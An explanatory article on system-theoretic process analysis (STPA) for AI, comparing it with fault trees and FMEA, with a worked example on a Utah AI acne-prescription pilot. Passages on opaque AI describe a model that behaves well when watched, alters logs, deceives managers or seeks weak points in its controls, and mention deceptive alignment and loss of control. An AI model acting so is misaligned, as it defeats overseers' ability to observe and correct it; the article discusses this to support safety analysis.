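# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI systems and their developers

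## Hazard analysis and the methods STPA is compared with

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for working out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on her theory that accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. She and John Thomas published its handbook in 2018. The analyst draws a diagram of the system's controllers (people, teams, programs or AI models), the commands they give and the feedback they receive, and then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. The method is common in aviation, defence and car-making. Researchers have applied it to AI products since about 2022, and since 2025 to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

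Supporters of STPA claim that it finds dangers that older methods and tests of the AI model itself tend to miss. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on a view of accidents that gives too little weight to software design, confused operators and poor management decisions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), describe STPA as well suited to complex systems that combine people and technology. In their example of a pipeline for releasing a large language model, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, the human override comes late, and a malicious user obtains instructions for making a pathogen. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control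 Risk* (2026), studied an AI coding agent working inside a generic frontier developer and concluded that developers should add hazard analysis of the whole system to their tests of models.

These claims come from people who favour STPA. Leveson invented it, and Carlucci and colleagues argued for setting aside fault trees and similar techniques without trying them on the same coding agent. Whether the claims hold depends partly on what the older methods can do, which their critics sometimes understate.

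### What a hazard analysis is for

A hazard analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders refuse to accept, such as injury, stolen data or lost control of infrastructure. Analysts work out which conditions could lead to a loss and how the system could get into them. They then turn the answers into requirements, for example an extra alarm, a second approval or a limit on what a program may do.

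The word "hazard" has two meanings in this literature. In STPA it means a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case external conditions. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, list a state in which the safeguards do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) often uses the word for a capability, property or tendency of the model. A model that can write working cyberattacks is itself a hazard in this second sense, whereas in STPA the hazard is that such a model is running without adequate safeguards.

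Unlike hazard analysts, testers give a model tasks and record what it does, such as how often it completes an attack or refuses a dangerous request. Touzet and colleagues call the scores inputs to a risk assessment, because they do not show who would misuse the model, against which target and by what route. A hazard analyst can start before the model is trained, and can study matters that no test of the model would cover, such as who reads the alerts, how quickly they act, and who has the authority to shut an agent down. But a hazard analysis cannot show how often a particular model will make a particular mistake, so someone still has to measure that.

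### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted outcome to its causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) is a standard guide to fault tree analysis.

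In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes the unwanted outcome, or top event, at the top of the page and lists its immediate causes underneath. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until reaching basic events that need no further breakdown. Logic gates connect each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

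The analyst can read the minimal cut sets off the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that produces the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. A set with only one member is a single failure that can cause the top event on its own. If the analyst has a probability for every basic event, and the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. When the cut sets are all improbable, the sum of their probabilities closely approximates the probability of the top event.

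Take a company that runs three safeguards on every answer its model gives: a keyword filter, a trained classifier and a second model that reviews the text. The top event is "a harmful answer reaches the user", and each safeguard misses 1 harmful answer in 100. The three misses sit under an AND gate, since all must occur together. If they are independent, the probability that a harmful answer gets through is

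0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that the three safeguards depend on one configuration file, and that an error in the file disables all of them for 1 harmful answer in 1,000. The tree gains an OR gate just below the top event, with the configuration error on one side and the three separate misses on the other. There are now two minimal cut sets, and the probability becomes roughly

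0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000.

Of a million harmful answers, about a thousand would reach users, compared with one in the first calculation. Making each safeguard more reliable would hardly help. If each of the three missed only 1 answer in 1,000, the probability of three separate misses would drop to 1 in a billion, but the total probability that all three miss an answer would stay at about 1 in 1,000.

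Engineers have known about this problem for decades and call it common cause failure. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a similar example, with three redundant components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If 1% of those failures have a shared cause, the probability of losing all three rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. They tell analysts to add a shared-cause event wherever a design relies on identical active components, and to treat a cut set of similar parts as a warning sign. A careful analyst can therefore include the faulty configuration file in a fault tree, but has to think of it first, and calculating probabilities doesn't help with that. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of 1 in a billion or lower "fictitious", because such figures generally mean that the analyst has overlooked more likely routes to the top event.

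Fault trees cover more than broken parts. The NASA handbook allows for human and software errors, and for "command faults", in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or place because it received a wrong signal. Its best-known exercise concerns a pressure tank that bursts if a pump runs for more than 60 seconds. One relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst, but the authors point out a more serious design flaw, which is that the control system monitors its own controls and not the pressure in the tank. Critics still often describe fault trees as a method for broken parts, and Carlucci and colleagues give this as a reason for setting them aside. They add that trees assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack.

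Other limits of fault trees are harder to get around. A fault tree treats each event as either happening or not, which suits a stuck valve better than a gradual decline in how carefully people work. Stamatelatos and colleagues also tell analysts to cut feedback loops, because otherwise a failure would appear as a cause of itself. If a controller and a machine exchange signals, the tree for the machine's failure includes faults that arise inside the controller but leaves out the case where the controller goes wrong because the machine sent it bad information. Feedback loops like this one are central to STPA.

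The handbook also advises against modelling errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the range of possible actions is almost unlimited. An AI agent with broad access raises a similar difficulty. Jackson and colleagues argue that the wider tradition of probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance, and that large language models in open-ended settings fit this assumption poorly.

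### Event trees, bow-ties and FMEA

An event tree works forwards from one initiating event. At each later step, the analyst asks whether a safety measure or human response succeeds or fails, and each path through the resulting branches ends in a different outcome. Each branch can carry a probability that depends on what has already happened. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing schemes. The analyst then asks whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences can detect the new attacks and, if not, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

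A bow-tie joins the two kinds of tree around one critical event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers drawn across the paths. Touzet and colleagues put "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" in the middle of theirs. The causes on the left include deceptive alignment (a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals), and the barriers there include interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's inner workings. On the right, an internationally coordinated shutdown is a barrier between the loss of control and a global catastrophe. Attack trees, common in computer security, resemble fault trees with an attacker's goal at the top.

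Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) produces a table rather than a tree. The analyst records how each component could fail, why, and what would follow. In an AI example from the same paper, the component is the training process that aligns a model with human feedback. The failure is deceptive alignment, the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Many teams then rank the rows by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection.

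The difference matters because much of the evidence on STPA compares it with FMEA. In an FMEA of the three safeguards above, each would have its own row, which would record that the other two should catch the miss. Neither the triple miss nor the faulty configuration file would have a row unless the analyst added one. A fault tree would normally include the triple miss. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against combining FMEA tables into a fault tree, because the tables do not record how the causes are related. So if a team using STPA finds a hazard that a team using FMEA missed, a team using a fault tree might have found it too.

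Some comparisons use a fifth method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which is common in the chemical industry. A team goes through a plant design and considers deviations from the designers' intent, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Leveson rates HAZOP above fault trees and bow-ties because a deviation can begin without a failure.

### Emergent, organisational and sociotechnical risk

The case for STPA on AI rests mainly on three kinds of risk, which overlap in practice.

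An emergent risk arises from the way parts interact, so nobody could find it by examining each part separately. Suppose an AI coding agent makes hundreds of small changes to a company's software. Every change passes review, yet together they weaken the restrictions on who can reach sensitive systems. Carlucci and colleagues identify this gap in the safeguards that frontier developers describe publicly, in which reviewers judge individual changes but not their cumulative effect. The idea of emergence is not unique to STPA. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) already stressed in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the predecessor of the NASA guide, that interaction generally makes a system more than the sum of its parts. The disagreement is over which method helps an analyst trace the interactions.

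Organisational risk comes from how an institution divides responsibility, authority and information. In the developers' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with the power to widen a model's deployment before a full audit, but none with the power to narrow it. The companies may well have such a role internally. If they don't, a team that foresees a problem may have nobody to go to who can order the deployment narrowed.

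A sociotechnical risk develops as people and technology adjust to each other. Reviewers who have watched a coding agent produce good work for months may start to check it less closely, just as the agent begins to write more code than they have time to read. The probability that a reviewer misses a flaw then changes with the agent's record and the reviewers' workload, though an analyst could enter it in a fault tree as a fixed number. An STPA analyst can draw the reviewers, the agent and the managers who set the workload on one map. For algorithms in public services, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a map that covers both the process around the algorithm and the wider arrangements for keeping it safe.

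### What "better" could mean

The claim that STPA is better than other methods contains several separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The simplest claim is that analysts who use STPA find more hazards. Hazards are easy to count, but the count is a weak measure because one team may record the same problem as five findings and another as one. A team can also record many findings and miss an important hazard. Leveson recounts a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues in which an expert HAZOP team at a fertiliser plant produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

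A more informative test is whether STPA finds different kinds of hazard from other methods, especially emergent, organisational and sociotechnical ones. For this test, the overlap between two methods' results matters more than the number of findings in each. Researchers need to check what each method misses, because STPA teams may also overlook component failures that an FMEA would catch. They also need to consider how important the findings are, since identifying one route to catastrophe is worth more than fifty trivial findings. They can ask independent experts to rate severity, or check the findings against accidents that the analysts did not know about, as Jamal and colleagues did.

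The STPA team at the fertiliser plant was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. This is encouraging evidence that STPA takes less effort, but it comes from one plant and one pair of teams. The analysts' training also affects comparisons between the methods. Leveson complains that many published comparisons match HAZOP experts against STPA beginners on very simple systems, which would make STPA look worse than it is.

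Carlucci and colleagues expect STPA results to depend on the analyst, since different people working from the same sources on the same system would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make analysts' judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. Fault trees depend on the analyst too. In the pressure tank exercise, the most common student error is to jump from the burst tank straight to the pressure switch, which leaves out the relay that accounts for most of the risk. If analysts vary this much, comparing one STPA team with one FMEA team cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people.

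## The theory: accidents as failures of control

STPA rests on a theory of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argued that investigators usually describe an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human mistake, and that this description fits fewer and fewer accidents. In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits. Leveson developed the theory at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012).

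### Accidents in which every part works

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it descended towards the planet. The lander slowed its fall with rocket engines, which the software was meant to switch off when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown. Investigators had no data from the descent, but the most probable explanation is that the legs briefly set off the sensors as they unfolded high above the surface. The software would then have treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up.

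According to Leveson, no component had failed. The sensors detected movement in the legs, and the software met its written requirements, which did not cover false signals. She calls this kind of loss a system accident, a term she took from the sociologist Charles Perrow. The harm comes from how the parts interact, so making each part more reliable would not prevent it.

This is why Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve meets its specification, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

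To keep the whole system safe, engineers need safety constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy to avoid hazards. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A warning about low oil in a gearbox arrived after the catalyst had been added, when the computer had just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer followed its instructions and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. The designers had missed the constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst does. For the software, this means always opening the water valve before the catalyst valve.

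### From the legislature to the machine

People and institutions enforce constraints too. Leveson draws a hierarchy with Congress and state legislatures at the top. Regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations are below them, followed by company management, project managers, operators, automatic controls and finally the physical process. Each level uses laws, standards, budgets or work instructions to limit what the level below may do. The higher level learns from audits, incident reports and whistleblowers whether those limits are working. One hierarchy covers a system's development and another covers its operation, and the two need to exchange information.

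Leveson finds that control was missing at more than one level in the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The O-rings meant to seal a joint in the booster rocket did not contain the hot gas. Managers had evidence of O-ring erosion from earlier flights and warnings from engineers about cold weather, but the launch reviews did not deal adequately with either.

Commands and information take time to travel between levels. New standards can take years, so when technology changes quickly, the lower levels may have to add to the rules they receive. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson says she would rather have company management take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in where companies won't or can't. This is awkward for AI because the companies that can react fastest are also under commercial pressure to cut corners.

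Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher whose work Leveson built on, argued in 1997 that such pressure moves organisations steadily towards the edge of safe operation. Each decision looks reasonable to the person making it, who cannot see what other departments are doing. Leveson's example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, the site of the worst industrial accident in history. Before the gas leak of 1984, the plant had stopped using refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff. The immediate trigger was a missing disk that should have blocked a pipe during washing, but Leveson argues that another small error would have caused a disaster if this one had not. Nobody can prove this about a single accident, though a similar leak the year before supports it. Rasmussen also held that organisations can watch for this drift because it follows predictably from known pressures.

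### Four conditions for control

Any controller has to meet four conditions, which Leveson takes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. The controller needs a goal, the power to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe it. For example, a security team in charge of an AI coding agent needs a rule about which systems the agent may change, the ability to cut off its access, an accurate idea of what it can do, and logs of its actions.

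Accidents show how each condition can be missing. The reactor computer's goal was inadequate because its instructions did not link the cooling water to the catalyst. When Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, exploded in 2014, staff lacked the means to act. They could not operate three containment valves remotely, and the fire kept them from closing the valves by hand immediately, according to Leveson's 2026 paper.

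The people at Moerdijk also had a wrong model of the process. They believed the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid they used to warm the reactor. Tests had once confirmed this, but the composition of the catalyst later changed and nobody repeated the tests. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the problem was observation. An indicator in the control room showed the command sent to a valve, but operators thought it showed the valve's actual position.

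In Leveson's view, system accidents most often result from a mismatch between a controller's model and reality. The Mars Polar Lander accident fits this description. The software had wrongly recorded a landing, and shutting down the engines would have been right if the spacecraft had landed.

Problems also arise when several controllers share a process. Leveson cites research on the steel industry by Jacques Leplat, who found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were a small part of the total. At one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and transport departments stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. In an AI company, a safety team and a product team could each assume that the other was checking an agent's permissions.

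Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an automated system to classify families by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the system relied on illegitimate inputs, took no account of how a false accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguard to rule out false accusations. The authorities had ample power to act, and could push families into debt on weak evidence. The four conditions don't cover this problem, because they list what a controller needs and not what happens when it has too much power.

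### The argument against tree-based methods

Leveson's case against fault trees, event trees and bow-ties runs roughly as follows:

1. These methods represent an accident as a chain of events, sometimes with branches, in which each event leads directly to the next.
2. The events are mostly failures of components or mistakes by people.
3. Software does not wear out or break. It contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended, when that turns out to be unsafe.
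4. Feedback, gradual adaptation and management decisions fit badly into a chain of direct causes.
5. Software and growing complexity make such accidents more common, so tree-based methods miss more and more of what matters.

The claim that fault trees contain mostly failures is the weakest, since the NASA handbook allows many other kinds of event. An analyst could draw a tree for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander with "engines stop too early" at the top, "software receives false touchdown signal" below it and "legs unfold" below that. The reactor accident would also fit, with an AND gate joining "catalyst goes in" and "an unrelated alarm freezes the cooling water flow". Leveson complains that many fault trees contain boxes labelled only "Software Fails". Such a box is useless, but the analyst could write something more specific.

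Thinking of the entry is harder. Someone drawing a fault tree asks what could directly cause the event above, and the familiar answer is that a part breaks. An STPA analyst takes each command in turn and asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or mistime it. Shutting down the engines is obviously dangerous before the lander reaches the ground, so the analyst asks why the software might shut them down early. This leads towards the leg sensors, although the analyst still has to learn from somebody that unfolding legs can set them off. A fault tree can express this cause, so its limit here is in the questions it leads analysts to ask.

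Analysts have to cut feedback loops to fit them into a fault tree, but some dangers exist only in the loop. Dobbe describes police software that predicts where crimes will happen. Officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the arrests become training data, and the retrained model directs officers back to the same streets. A fault tree could include "biased training data", but it would not show the bias growing with each round. Similarly, a tree could show the cost-cutting at Bhopal as the shared cause of several missing defences, but not as a gradual decline.

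Leveson also objects that analysts choose event chains arbitrarily. In 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo and the flight computer selected a different beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step, ranging from the pilots' haste to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. An investigator could complete the chain with any of them and stop there. A STAMP analysis includes all seven at their different levels of the control hierarchy. But its analysts still have to decide which controllers to draw and how far up the hierarchy to go, so some arbitrariness remains.

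In her 2026 paper, Leveson adds, without citing a study, that no attempt to extend the older methods to software has succeeded in practice. Her theory gives good reason to expect STPA will prompt analysts to find things they would leave out of a tree, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Objections to STAMP

Perrow was more pessimistic than Leveson about system accidents, arguing that some are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems because nobody can foresee every interaction. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) replies from Leveson's side that analysts usually cannot predict every scenario, but they can prevent whole classes of accident by replacing hazardous materials, separating parts that affect each other or adding interlocks. For instance, an AI developer that keeps an agent off its production servers does not need to foresee every mistake the agent could make there,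 but it loses any useful work the agent would have done on them.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks the field pays too much attention to what goes wrong. He argues that people keep systems running by constantly adjusting to circumstances, and that accidents occur when ordinary adjustments happen to combine badly. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how these variations spread. On this view, strict constraints could suppress the improvisation that safety depends on. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) responds at length and discusses his model alongside the chain-of-events models she rejects. She had already written in 2004 that people and organisations can adapt safely as long as they stay within the constraints. The two approaches may conflict less in practice than in theory, since Carlucci and colleagues applied both FRAM and STPA to the same coding agent and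 describe the findings as complementary.

STAMP also offers little help in quantifying risk. In 2026 Leveson defined risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by probability and severity. This effectiveness has no unit, so a manager who can afford only one of two safeguards would struggle to compare them.

A more basic difficulty is that almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight, which makes the theory hard to refute. Leveson proposed a more modest hypothesis in 2004, that system theory is a useful way to analyse accidents. Her evidence was a handful of accidents that she and her colleagues had analysed. She judged their results more complete than the official reports, but she was assessing a method she had invented.

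### AI safety as a property of the whole system

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses Leveson's ideas to criticise the first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts. The report's definition of a system included AI models and components such as interfaces and content filters, but left out users and organisations. It defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe argues confuses safety with reliability. A highly accurate facial recognition system can help its owners persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but this doesn't make flying unsafe, because pilots get updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes.

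Dobbe also takes up Leveson's "curse of flexibility": software lacks the physical limits that constrain other engineering, so programmers can easily write programs that nobody fully understands. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because its developers cannot explain its inner workings and they sell it for uses they know little about. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that something simpler may make more sense for many safety-critical jobs.

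Dobbe accepts that training techniques can make a model more reliable, and objects only to calling the result safe. But these techniques matter more for some developers than the argument suggests. A company that lets anyone download its model has little control over the systems others build with it, so training is one of the few places where the company can apply a constraint. Dobbe had also warned in 2022 that it would be naive to expect system safety methods to transfer easily to AI, which is so flexible that even formulating the constraints is difficult.

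Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have a background in critical software, reach a similar position. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) compares AI developers' safety frameworks with the way engineers treat systems such as aircraft flight controls. Their later paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", their term for attempts to make the model itself trustworthy. They consider aligning opaque models intractable, and would treat each model as an untrusted component with independent checks on what it does.

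Their approach suits a self-driving car, where a lot of conventional engineering surrounds the AI. It is harder to apply to an assistant that is little more than a language model. Often nobody can specify a correct answer in advance, and checking the answer may require another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want checkers that differ from the models they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. A checker and a model that learned from similar data could miss the same things, which would be a common cause failure.

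Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Leveson about assurance. They want developers to produce an assurance case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system has the properties it needs. Leveson believes that such work often comes too late and turns into an effort to show that a finished design is safe. She points to the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that the assurance work on the Nimrod had aimed to show the aircraft was safe instead of looking for dangerous features.

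### Processes that are opaque, learn or have aims of their own

Leveson developed STAMP for systems such as aircraft and chemical plants and the people who run them. Nobody fully understands how an advanced AI model works, further training can change it, and it may pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The objections above are easier to answer than the question of whether a theory of control still holds for such a process.

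Opacity is a problem because a controller needs a model of what it controls. But Leveson requires only that the model be complete enough for the controller to keep the system within its safety constraints. A security team can know that an agent has no access to the payroll system without knowing how the agent reasons. But the less the team understands about the agent, the more it has to rely on blunt restrictions like this, which make the agent less useful.

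STAMP can also account for learning. Leveson borrows Leplat's term "asynchronous evolution" for a change in one part of a system that the other parts do not keep up with. The designers of early heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay still in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to fit pacemakers in children, and the safety analysis no longer held. An update to an AI model could undermine its overseers' assumptions in the same way. The overseers can repeat the analysis after every update only if updates come slowly enough.

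A system with aims of its own is the most difficult case. An AI model that was trying to escape its restrictions might look for weak points in the control structure, unlike a hazard such as sensor noise. It could behave well whenever its overseers were watching, which would make their observations misleading. It could also act on the controllers above it, for example by altering logs or deceiving managers. Some AI safety researchers therefore doubt that safety engineering is a good guide. They argue that safety engineers mostly manage complicated systems built from parts that people understand, whereas the danger here lies in a single part that nobody understands and that may be working against its overseers. Some also doubt that constraints could hold an AI system whose general abilities match or exceed a human's.

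Defenders of STAMP can answer that it has always covered people, who also have their own aims. *Systems Analysis AI Alignment and the Principal Agent* makes the related point that controllers' individual objectives have to fit the constraints of the whole system, a familiar problem in companies that reward the wrong behaviour. Leveson also recommends STPA for security, because the analyst looks for any scenario that leads to a loss, whether or not somebody intends it. But while an analyst can imagine what a thief or a dishonest employee is able to do, a sufficiently capable AI system might find a route to a loss that no analyst had thought of.

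In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use STAMP to work out how people could lose control of a system in which AI is either the controller or the thing being controlled. They leave out alignment and do not fully address self-improving systems or systems with several AI agents. They call it an open question whether their framework could apply to artificial general intelligence, and say there can be no evidence yet. Bloomfield and Rushby considered artificial general intelligence remote in October 2025, but AI has advanced quickly since.

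If an AI model can hide its behaviour from its overseers, an STPA analyst can record that the overseers can no longer observe it, but STAMP provides no method for restoring that ability. Restoring it would probably take research on the model itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer the effort to go into the system around the model.

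## How an STPA is done, with a worked example

The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides STPA into four steps. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out why each might happen. The steps are also the basis of SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA, and researchers have adapted them to AI products. Analysts usually return to earlier steps, because a later step often turns up a hazard or a controller that they left out.

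The steps are easier to follow with a small AI system as the example. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app scores how severe the acne is. The pilot accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers the others to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

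*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the physicians' role shrinks over three stages of the pilot. In the approval stage, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the review stage, which runs up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions afterwards. In the sampling stage, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The following analysis is an illustration, not a finding about Nolla Health. It is based on news reports and one public document, with assumptions where these lack details. The company may already guard against every problem described here.

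### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by asking everyone with a stake in the system what they value, and turns each answer into a loss. Patients care about their health and privacy, and the company and the state presumably want the pilot to run its course. This gives three losses:

- L-1: A patient suffers injury or lasting harm.
- L-2: Someone without permission obtains a patient's photographs or medical history.
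- L-3: The pilot ends early.

Next the analyst decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. Similarly, Nolla Health cannot control whether a patient becomes pregnant, but it has some control over whether she keeps using a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

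The hazards are states of the system inside this boundary. The analyst links each one to the losses it could cause:

- H-1: A patient is using a treatment that is unsuitable for them [L-1, L-3].
- H-2: A patient who needs treatment or a doctor's attention is not getting it [L-1, L-3].
- H-3: People without permission can see patients' photographs or medical histories [L-2, L-3].

The analyst writes a safety constraint by inverting a hazard. H-1 becomes "patients must not use treatments that are unsuitable for them". A second constraint applies if the first fails, and requires someone to find out that a patient is using an unsuitable treatment and stop it before it does harm.

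Beginners often list causes at this point, such as "the AI misreads a photograph". This narrows the search too early, because a patient can end up with the wrong cream even if the AI reads every photograph correctly. Another common mistake is to write "the AI issues an unsafe prescription", which doesn't specify what would make a prescription unsafe. Leveson and Thomas also suggest merging hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. In a large project, the analyst can split them again later. H-1, for instance, could be split into treatments that are unsuitable from the first day and treatments that become unsuitable afterwards.

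### The control structure

For the second step, the analyst needs to know who can give commands to whom, and what each of them finds out about the results. The product is a diagram with the highest authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. A table can hold the same information:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah regulators | The company | Approve the pilot; change its terms | Monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes |
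| Company management | The AI and the physicians | Choose the drug list; set the rules for referring patients; set the size of the review sample; update the software | Results of reviews; patients' complaints |
| Physician | The AI's prescriptions and the patient's treatment | Approve a prescription (approval stage only); put a treatment on hold | Prescriptions to review, with photographs and medical histories; patients whom the AI refers |
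| AI | The patient's treatment | Prescribe a treatment; refer the patient to a physician | Photographs; medical history; weekly check-ins |
| Patient | Their own skin | Apply the treatment | How the skin looks and feels |

The top row combines two state bodies, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Under the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the office relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months, in consultation with the division. The agreement says this is not an endorsement of the company's AI. The weekly check-ins and monthly reports come from a local news story, KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The feedback to company management and the physician's power to put a treatment on hold are assumptions.

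Drawing the structure can expose problems before the analysis itself begins. According to KSL, the monthly reports cover the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. If the company missed a harm, the regulators would miss it too, unless patients complained to the state directly.

The structure also changes as the pilot goes on. In the approval stage, a physician must consent before a prescription reaches a pharmacy, but in the later stages physicians can only step in afterwards. An analyst would therefore draw a separate diagram for each stage.

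News reports disagree about where each stage ends. Bruce describes reviews up to the 500th patient, KSL mentions roughly 500 further patients after the first 100, and Sunil counts prescriptions instead of patients. The company presumably has an exact rule, but an analyst would want to see it. One patient can receive several prescriptions, so if the software ended the approval stage at the 100th prescription while the physicians expected it to end at the 100th patient, some patients would get a treatment that nobody had approved, and the physicians would not know.

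If the design can still change, the analyst can work out what feedback each controller needs. Suppose the AI is responsible for stopping a treatment that no longer suits the patient. It then needs information about pregnancies, new medicines and skin reactions, which the app has to collect.

A frequent mistake in this step is to label the arrows "command" and "status", which gives the analyst nothing to examine later. Another is to assume that controllers always obey commands. An arrow from the AI to the patient means only that the AI can tell the patient what to do. The patient may still use twice as much cream or none at all. Confusing a command with feedback does less damage, because the same problem should come up again in the fourth step, according to Leveson and Thomas.

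### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command from the control structure and asks when it would lead to one of the hazards. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to give a command that the situation requires, gives one that is dangerous in the circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon.

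The table applies all four to one command from the AI and one from the physician. It assumes that the AI's drug list includes a retinoid, a type of acne drug that doctors generally avoid prescribing during pregnancy.

| Type | AI: prescribe a treatment | Physician: put a treatment on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not prescribe a treatment when the patient has acne that will scar without one [H-2] | The physician does not put a treatment on hold when it is unsuitable for the patient [H-1] |
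| Given | The AI prescribes a retinoid when the patient is pregnant [H-1] | The physician puts a treatment on hold when it suits the patient and the acne is getting worse [H-2] |
| Wrong time or order | The AI prescribes a treatment before the patient has finished entering their allergies [H-1] | The physician puts a treatment on hold weeks after the patient has had a severe reaction to it [H-1] |
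| Wrong duration | The AI keeps a patient on a retinoid after she becomes pregnant [H-1] | The physician lifts the hold while the patient's skin is still inflamed [H-1] |

Duration matters only for commands that continue over time. A prescription counts as one here because it covers weeks or months of treatment. The analyst could instead treat "start" and "stop" as separate commands. The pregnancy case in the bottom row would then be listed as the AI failing to give a stop command.

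Each entry names the controller, the command, what is wrong with it, the situation that makes it dangerous and the hazard that follows. People most often leave out the situation. "The AI prescribes a retinoid, which harms the patient" describes a result but does not tell a designer when the AI must not prescribe the drug. Writing "the AI prescribes a retinoid because it believes the patient is not pregnant" is also a mistake, because the belief is a possible cause, and causes belong in the fourth step.

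Leveson and Thomas would also keep an entry that a safeguard already covers, though analysts are tempted to drop it. STPA considers the worst case, and the safeguard might not work. The pilot adds a practical reason to keep such entries. A physician would probably notice a retinoid prescription for a pregnant patient during the approval stage, but the physician's prior approval ends after the 100th patient.

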